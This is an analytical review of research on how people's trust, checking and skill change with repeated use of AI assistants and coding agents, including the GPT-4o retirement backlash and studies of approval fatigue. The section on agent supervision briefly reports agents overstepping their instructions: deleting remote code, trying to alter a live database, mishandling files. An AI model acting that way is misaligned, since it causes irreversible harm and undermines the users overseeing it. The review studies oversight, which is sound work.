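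OpenAI reversed course within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back GPT-4o, raise the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and show users which model was answering them. GPT-4o returned as an option for paying subscribers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

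In September, however, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked, including GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some users who depended on it for work had spent a long time learning its quirks and building prompts around them. Others objected mainly to having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

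Wu found a similar pattern in a larger collection of 61,846 posts through March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Neither study can show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users, because both researchers searched for the campaign's own hashtag and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

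*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that attachment research supports seeing the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. For some users it could have been both. Bansal's experiment shows that people who have adapted to one model can do worse with a more accurate one, at least for a while. A writer whose prompts stopped working therefore had a practical reason to complain, even if GPT-5 was better on average.

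OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that user feedback had led it to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and more settings for warmth and tone. The 0.1% is a share of all users, including non-subscribers, so it probably understates how many would have chosen GPT-4o if they could. OpenAI then removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations get more time to adjust, because OpenAI offers them some older models for a limited transition period (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

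The campaign to bring back GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others could run it. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that users objected again in November, when OpenAI announced that model's retirement, and that some called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. We can't tell from news reports of complaints how many people minded. But GPT-5.6 was one of GPT-4o's successors, so the objections to its retirement suggest that people can become attached to whichever model they are used to, and not only to GPT-4o's unusual warmth.

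## Do people defer more and question less after repeated use?

Chat logs can't show whether people accept more of an assistant's answers the longer they use it. Researchers have to follow the same people over several sessions and record what they do with the answers. They also need to know how much people defer the first time, because deference that starts near its maximum has little room to grow.

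### How much do people defer in a single session?

Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people let an AI's answer override their own judgement. Their experiments secretly varied whether the AI was right. According to Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

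Shaw and Nave recorded whether people's answers were right, but not whether people would rather have given no answer. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose details that it nearly always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

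The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prewritten AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

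In experiment 2, people without money at stake got 28% of the questions right on their own and only 10% with the AI, but their average confidence rose from about 30 out of 100 to about 76. Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and got 16% right with the AI available instead of 11%.

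Marcoccia and colleagues argue that since the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation can't explain why people stopped declining to answer. They suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. But the participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong. With ten cents to gain or lose, answering pays on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 2, people who had access to the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that was how likely they thought they were to be right, they expected to gain 4.7 cents by answering a typical question. They may have had a normal threshold but too high an opinion of the AI. In that case, learning the AI's true error rate on such questions should make them willing to say "I don't know" again.

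The experiments also don't estimate how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. When the researchers put the same questions to three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

Still, reliance started high. When people already decline only 1–6% of questions, more practice with the AI can hardly lower that figure. Jones and colleagues found similarly high and steady reliance among students who got no feedback.

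### Does acceptance grow with use?

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the model. One kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. After each session, people rated the model and how much they agreed with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today."

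With each session, people in all three groups rated the model as more competent and useful and felt closer to it, at about the same rate. They also became more willing to act on its advice. In the group without personalisation, agreement rose by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a point between the first day and the last. Ratings of how appropriately the model behaved didn't change, so people weren't just giving higher marks for everything.

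A third of a point is a small rise, and repeated use may not be the cause. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so the random assignment can show only whether one version had a larger effect than another. A comparison group of people who spent the same five days discussing the same topics with a friend, or writing about them in a diary, would have shown how much of the change came from thinking about their relationships every day.

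The order of the topics is another possible cause. The topics start with people's ideals for a healthy relationship and end with planning a difficult conversation they need to have. If everyone took them in that order, the last day's advice was easier to act on than the first day's, regardless of how people felt about the model.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to act on the advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. The researchers note that the personalised models also had different instructions, which may explain the gap. They also suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them already, but this can't be the reason in the group whose model drew on earlier conversations, because there were none on the first day.

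The study ended with a behavioural test in which participants listed up to twenty uses for a paperclip. They expected ten cents for each physically possible use, plus two dollars if every use they listed was possible. They could open a window with twenty suggestions from an AI assistant, ten of which the researchers regarded as impossible, such as slicing bread and extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more of the ten good ones, but this result was exploratory.

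The test has two weaknesses. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible, such as using a magnetised paperclip as a compass needle. People also took the test only once, at the end, so it can't show whether five days of use had made them more accepting than they were at the start.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the right answer, then judged it again. To see how the conversations changed, the researchers counted phrases from lists written by a language model, such as "you're right" and "totally" for agreement, and "how do you know" and "are you sure" for questioning.

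By this count, users' agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. The paper also gives the starting figure as 23.0%, in its discussion and in a figure caption, but agreement rose either way. The clear change came between the first and second sessions, and the difference between the second and third could be chance.

Rani and colleagues describe this as a shift towards "uncritical acceptance". But they had tested the chatbot on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so it should have been right about nearly all the rest. When users started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when they started with the right one, they kept it in 99%. They had very few wrong answers to accept from the chatbot, and may simply have learned that it was reliable.

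The chatbot's messages changed too. Counted the same way, its questions to users fell from 36.0% to 25.7%, while phrases that introduce its own reasoning, such as "this suggests", rose from 16.9% to 24.8%. People more naturally answer "that makes sense" to a claim than to a question, so users may have agreed more partly because the chatbot gave them more claims to agree with.

Some participants also moved in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. The researchers compared what each participant wrote about the chatbot in the first and last sessions. About 27% went from scepticism to confidence in it, while 12% became more critical. Another 22% said throughout that they relied on their own judgement, and 18% were positive throughout. The researchers describe the remaining 21% as having become passive.

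These groups are less distinct than they appear from the percentages, because someone can become more critical of an assistant and still let it do more of the work. The same quotation, from the participant who admitted to having been "fairly passive", is used as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism. It fits both because it is partly a complaint that the chatbot hadn't taught them much.

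### Do people question and check less?

Rani and colleagues found that users agreed with the chatbot more as the month went on, but their results don't support their suggestion that users also questioned it less. Questioning rose from 12.8% in the first session to 17.7% in the second, then ended at 15.6%. Only the rise was statistically significant. The paper's discussion section gives figures for the early weeks, 15.6% and 19.9%, that don't match these results. Phrases that suggest independent thought, such as "I think" and "maybe", stayed at 6–7% throughout.

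Counting phrases also can't tell a token question from a serious challenge, and it misses any check that a user makes outside the conversation.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people factual questions about news and history videos. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. To measure checking directly, the researchers logged whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The questions came in three rounds of three, all in one sitting, so the study shows how fast people adapt within a session, not over weeks.

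Between the first round and the third, the share of answers for which people used the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video rose by 15 percentage points for videos under a minute and 17 points for longer ones. The share for which they watched that part and didn't use the assistant fell by 10 points for the shorter videos and 6 points for the longer ones.

While the assistant was accurate, this was a sensible change. With the longer videos, people who had its help but hadn't watched the relevant part were right about 85% of the time, compared with 86% for people who watched it without an assistant. By the second round, having the assistant also cut the time the task took by about 30%.

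In the third round, the researchers secretly switched some people to an assistant that gave plausible but wrong answers. Those who didn't watch the relevant part now got only about 20% of the questions right, yet average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5. Those who did watch it were only 5 to 9 points less accurate than people without an assistant.

However, people checked the deceptive assistant's answers more often. After asking it, they went to the video for 15.7% of answers about short videos and 13.8% about longer ones, compared with 7.9% and 9.9% for the accurate assistant. The time they took was consistent with this. In the third round, the accurate assistant saved people 15% of their time on short videos, while people with the deceptive one took slightly longer than those with no assistant.

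Nobody had told these people that anything was wrong, so some answers must have looked odd enough to make them check the video. Anyone who caught one false answer then had a reason to check the next. But most of those who went straight to the assistant had no way to find out that it had changed, and their confidence suggests that they didn't find out.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* asked students and staff at a German institute how they solve difficult problems. In the first wave, 3 of 21 people described a routine that combined ChatGPT with an internet search. In the last wave, six months later, 12 of 23 did. Routines that used ChatGPT without a search rose from 2 of 21 people to 11 of 35 in the middle wave, then fell to 3 of 23. The average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 in the first wave to 4.9 in the last on an eight-point scale, so people in the last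 wave trusted AI more but were also more likely to use it alongside another source.

That is encouraging but not firm evidence that people verified more. In nine of those twelve cases, people searched before using ChatGPT, so they may have turned to it because they hadn't found an answer. Some people also left or joined between waves, and with groups this small, a few newcomers with different habits could have produced the whole change.

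### Do people turn away from other advisers, or become dependent?

Someone who finds an assistant more and more useful might consult other people less. *Tailored to you* reports that five days of AI advice made two of its three groups less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but the evidence in the paper doesn't establish that effect.

Before and after the study, people rated on a seven-point scale how comfortable they would be asking each kind of adviser about personal issues. Adjusted for the initial ratings, final comfort was 0.62 points higher with the chatbot than with friends, 0.66 higher than with experts and 1.26 higher than with acquaintances.

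These are gaps between human advisers and the chatbot, and a gap can open because ratings of the chatbot rise or because ratings of human advisers fall. Suppose someone starts at 5 for both a friend and a chatbot. The gap will be 0.6 whether she ends at 5 for the friend and 5.6 for the chatbot, or at 4.4 for the friend and 5 for the chatbot. Only in the second case has she become less comfortable with her friend. The average ratings of human advisers before and after would show whether they fell, but the paper doesn't report them.

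The wording of the question also changed. At the start, it was about "an AI chatbot", with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. At the end, it was about the chatbot the person had used for the past five days. People may well be more comfortable with a chatbot they know than with chatbots in general, so the new wording could have widened the gap by itself.

People randomly assigned a model that had a profile of them ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than people assigned a model with no personal information. The researchers suggest that a model working from a profile may seem more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a human adviser, but they didn't test that explanation.

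In a five-week experiment in 2024, Chandra and colleagues assigned 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, such as managing stress, while 60 others carried on as usual. The assigned group reported growing attachment to the AI and more satisfaction with it, but self-reported dependence didn't measurably increase in either group.

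Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of these people again a year later. The two original groups didn't differ significantly in dependence, attitudes to AI, loneliness or anything else the researchers had planned to compare. This is evidence against a large, lasting effect from five weeks of encouraged use. But the groups had only 69 and 45 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect, and the comparison group had been free to use AI all along.

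The follow-up also measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with their life. It was rare, with an average score of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and only seven people above the midpoint. People who dropped out were younger and more impulsive, and more of them had reported a mental-health condition, so the survey may have missed some of those most at risk.

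People who had reported stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment, whether for practical help, entertainment, company or escape, tended to report more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for most of this association, and how often people used AI accounted for much less. Suh and colleagues conclude that the risk lies in a "drift" towards emotional use. But they asked only once what people used AI for, in the same survey that measured the problems, so they can't show that anyone drifted, as they partly acknowledge. The two questionnaires also seem to overlap. The scale from which they took their measure of problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is itself a way of managing feelings, so the overlap alone would produce some correlation.

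How much people use AI is different from whether they can control their use. A programmer who uses an assistant all day may have no trouble stopping, while someone who uses it for half an hour each night may find it very hard to stop. Neither the amount of use nor the difficulty of stopping shows whether a person accepts wrong answers.

### Trust, delegation and acceptance

The studies measured at least three different things: what people say about an assistant, whether they choose to use it for a task, and what they do with its answers. Many of the findings seem to conflict only if all three are treated as a single quantity called "reliance."

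Suppose the paralegal has fifty contracts to summarise each week. By the tenth week, she has learned that the assistant handles unusual contracts badly, so she does those herself.

| | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust in the assistant, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Contracts she gives it | 40 | 25 |
| Summaries she checks | 20 | 5 |
| Summaries she accepts unchecked | 20 | 20 |
| Share of summaries she accepts unchecked | 50% | 80% |

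Four studies of this user would produce different results, all of them correct. A survey would show that she trusted the assistant less, and a study of delegation would show that she used it less. A study of what she did with its summaries would show that she had become much more accepting, but a count of the summaries she left unchecked would show no change.

They also wouldn't show whether she was using the assistant better or worse. If the 25 contracts she still gives it are routine ones on which it rarely makes mistakes, accepting 80% of the summaries unchecked may be closer to calibrated reliance than accepting 50% of a mixed batch. But if it makes mistakes just as often on the routine contracts and they are harder to spot, she is worse off, even though she trusts it less.

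Even stated trust has more than one part. In the study of students and staff in Germany, ratings of AI's reliability rose while ratings of how safely it handles data fell from 5.9 to 4.9 out of eight. Ratings of "trust in AI" in general could have risen or fallen, depending on whether people had reliability or data safety in mind.

The experiments on film questions show most clearly that people can delegate less to an AI without becoming less accepting of its answers. When money was at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often. In experiment 4, Marcoccia and colleagues removed that choice by displaying the AI's answer with every question. People then declined to answer only 1% of the time without money at stake and 7% with it, almost the same rates as when they had to ask for advice. Someone who decides to consult AI less may therefore still accept much of its advice if a search engine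 or word processor displays it unasked.

The repeated-use studies here provide some evidence that people warm to an assistant and agree with it more over days or weeks, but they don't show whether people become worse at rejecting its mistakes. To test this, a study would have to give the same people some wrong answers early on and comparable ones weeks later, and compare how many they accept. None of these studies did. *Tailored to you* offered bad suggestions only at the end, and Rani and colleagues removed the news items their chatbot got wrong. Møller and colleagues planted wrong answers, but only in the last round of a single session.

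## How does supervision change when the assistant acts on its own?

A bad answer does no harm until someone uses it, but an AI agent (an assistant that runs commands, edits files or sends messages by itself) can do harm before its user has read anything. Suppose the paralegal's firm gives her an agent that updates the contract register and emails clients. She can correct a contract summary it gets wrong, but she can't take back an email it sends to the wrong client.

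A user can require the agent to stop for her approval before each action, or she can let it run and interrupt when she sees something going wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, also describes setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and reviewing its finished work.

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents first. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each request led to about ten actions on average, so users have a lot to approve or watch.

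### More automatic approval and more interruptions

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, researchers compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.)

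Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who is asked to approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when necessary, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring. But the same figures could mean that experienced users pay less attention. If nobody is checking the agent, it can go further wrong before the user notices, and may then need more correction.

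According to Anthropic's classification of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons don't show how closely users were watching, because both a watchful user and a distracted one would sometimes need to correct the agent. The time between a mistake and the user's correction would help show this.

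Turns also differ in length. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a request from a novice at the task led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but suppose new and experienced users differed by as much. Experienced users would then interrupt a larger share of turns than new users (9% versus 5%) but let more actions pass between interruptions (about 133 versus 100).

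Switching to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions either. If the interruption rate in each mode stayed fixed and only the share of automatic sessions changed, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others to produce Anthropic's figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

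### Who are the experienced users?

Anthropic's comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by publication, someone had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start. Suppose 100 new users all use the agent equally often, and 20 of them always use automatic approval while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but 50 of the 80 quit, the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

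At the time, Claude Code required manual approval unless users changed the setting, so some of the rise may also come from people finding an option they would have wanted on the first day. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give its agent more freedom.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may intervene less because they are paying less attention or because the agent needs less help.

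Supervision looks steadier in independent logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, mostly open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Both rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. The study didn't compare users by experience, so data from newcomers could be hiding a change among long-term users.

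Frequent pushback doesn't guarantee good supervision. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote some themselves. But an automated scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in commits written entirely by the agent. Differences in the kinds of project may explain some of that gap.

### Why do users accept nearly every prompt?

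Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the high acceptance rate could also mean that users checked each action and found nearly all of them harmless.

Suppose an agent asks two users to approve the same 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful, such as deleting a folder of client records. Each user rejects 70 harmless actions that they consider unnecessary. The attentive user also rejects the deletion, so she accepts 929 actions, or 92.9%. The inattentive user approves it and accepts 930, or 93.0%. Their acceptance rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the inattentive user has lost the records.

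Accepting a prompt without reading it carefully can be sensible. If one prompt in a thousand would approve a harmful action, and careful reading takes ten seconds and catches 80% of these, then reading every prompt carefully saves time only if a harmful action takes more than about three and a half hours to fix. An overwritten scratch file takes far less, but some mistakes take far more. In incidents at Anthropic, one agent deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to alter a live database.

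Many developers say they pay more attention to risky permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. One interviewee, explaining the appeal of blanket approval, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

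### What happens when a prompt is dangerous?

To distinguish fatigue from well-founded approval, researchers need to know how people respond to the rare harmful prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though the command would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

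Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could ordinary learning, since fifty harmless prompts are evidence that the next will be harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people. Those who got through fifty prompts may have been quicker to approve them from the start.

Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because about 83% missed it even early on. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Still, the miss rate is much stronger evidence of poor checking than an acceptance rate, which Anthropic now puts at 97%. Anthropic also says users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to list some files.

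Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 80 to automatic approval and 31 to uninformative prompts. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more discerning. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for broad categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

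The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. People in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. They had mostly chosen "ask", which left the decision for later, and then said yes.

Anthropic's remedy is "auto mode", in which another model checks actions and blocks those it classes as risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. New users who keep this default approve few actions by hand, so future rates of automatic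 approval will be a poor measure of growing trust.

### Do reviewers become more lenient?

Developers can also catch an agent's mistakes by reviewing its finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents over about seven months in 2025. They split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

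Comments on specific lines of code also fell, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that approval was becoming a reflex. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code just as closely.

That argument is weak because reviewers often comment to point out problems, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent should also spend less time checking its work. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything, but this is also what one would expect if the agents were improving. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure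 of the quality of the agents' code over time.

Developers who review code carefully don't always approve actions carefully. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. They may have watched the agent more closely instead, since 57% of all respondents said they monitored its output and intervened when needed.

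Long-term records of the same developers would be better evidence than surveys. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares logs from AI adopters and other programmers over time, but it measures activity in the code editor, such as typing, editing and debugging. Those measures can't show whether people read a permission prompt or noticed an agent going wrong.

### Can users see when to step in?

Active monitoring works only if users notice when something is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory study of 36 people, who each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two tasks, a silent defect that passed the checks in two others, and no defect in the remaining two.

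Participants readily spotted the visible failures but missed 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If that holds more widely, using agents more won't by itself make someone a better supervisor.

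A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, probably reading or thinking about the code. Counts of approvals and interruptions would not include that work.

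## What happens to effort and skill when the assistant is taken away?

Catching an assistant's silent mistakes takes skill, and people who let the assistant do the work may practice that skill less. Withdrawal tests, in which researchers take the assistant away, can show whether people's skills suffer.

### What a withdrawal test measures

Suppose the paralegal's firm randomly divides its trainees into two groups and tests how well they spot faulty clauses. Each group finds 50%. For the next month, one group works with an assistant and finds 90%, while the other works without one. The firm then tests everyone again without the assistant. The first group now finds 60% and the second 70%.

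The drop from 90% to 60% shows only that the assistant was useful. The effect of having used it is the ten-point gap between 60% and 70%, because the second group's score shows what the trainees would have learned without it. The first group started at 50%, so it hasn't lost any skill, but it has gained less than it could have. Many experiments on AI assistance have people learn or practise something, so a low score afterwards often means that they learned less, not that they lost an ability.

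A low score also doesn't show whether people couldn't solve the problems or didn't try, or whether they would do better the next day.

### Three experiments on giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure effort as well as ability. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

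In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

The second experiment, with 667 people, began with three easy fraction problems that everyone did unaided. This time the control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared at the same point as the assistant. The third experiment used much the same design with 201 people and reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

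The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

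The large gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the assistant's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

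If the AI group began with the same proportion of weak participants, about 44 weak participants stayed in it. Suppose those 44 solved none of the last three problems, and everyone else did exactly as well as the control group. The AI group would then average 56%, close to the actual 57%, even if using AI had done no harm. This is an extreme case, since some of the 44 would surely have solved something, but it shows how little we can conclude from the first experiment alone.

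Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and largely fix it in their second experiment. They excluded people who solved none of the easy problems given before anyone had AI, which removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. A 6-point gap is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. A similar gap remained among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

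The evidence that people gave up is less consistent. Skipped problems count as unsolved, but extra skipping can account for at most about half of the six-point gap in the second experiment. The difference in skipping is clearest in the reading experiment, but there the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. In both of these experiments, the researchers encouraged only the control group to take their time. In the second experiment, they also recommended pen and paper to that group alone, which may have made its members less inclined to skip a hard fraction problem.

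### Answer-seekers and hint-seekers

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

Because people chose how to use the assistant, the results don't show that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. Those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions from the start. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems, but performance on three one-step sums is a poor predictor of who will persist with a harder problem.

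The remaining 12% show how much this kind of choice can matter. They reported not using the assistant, yet they solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Not using the assistant is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal, but they also write that the results show how reliance on AI "negatively impacts persistence".

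### Do people come to expect immediate answers?

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If an assistant finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels like more effort than it used to. That would make the assistant more tempting the next time, which would strengthen the expectation. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of.

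Both ideas are plausible, but none of the three experiments tests them. The researchers report no measure of how long people expected a problem to take, how hard it felt or how confident they were. At least three other explanations fit the results:

- **Less practice.** People who copied answers had done less arithmetic than the control group by the time of the test. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was also identical to one of the earlier problems, which gave an advantage to anyone who had already worked it out. People who are out of practice may also skip more, so skipping isn't a pure measure of motivation.
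- **Contrast with easier work.** A hard problem may feel worse after ten minutes of easy ones, whatever made them easy. This effect could wear off within minutes and needn't involve any lasting expectation about AI.
- **Annoyance.** The researchers took away a useful tool without warning and then asked for more work at the same pay. The control group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but it held only solutions they had already seen.

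Liu also seems to have practice in mind. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* quotes her as saying the concern is about "the productive struggle that builds skill over time".

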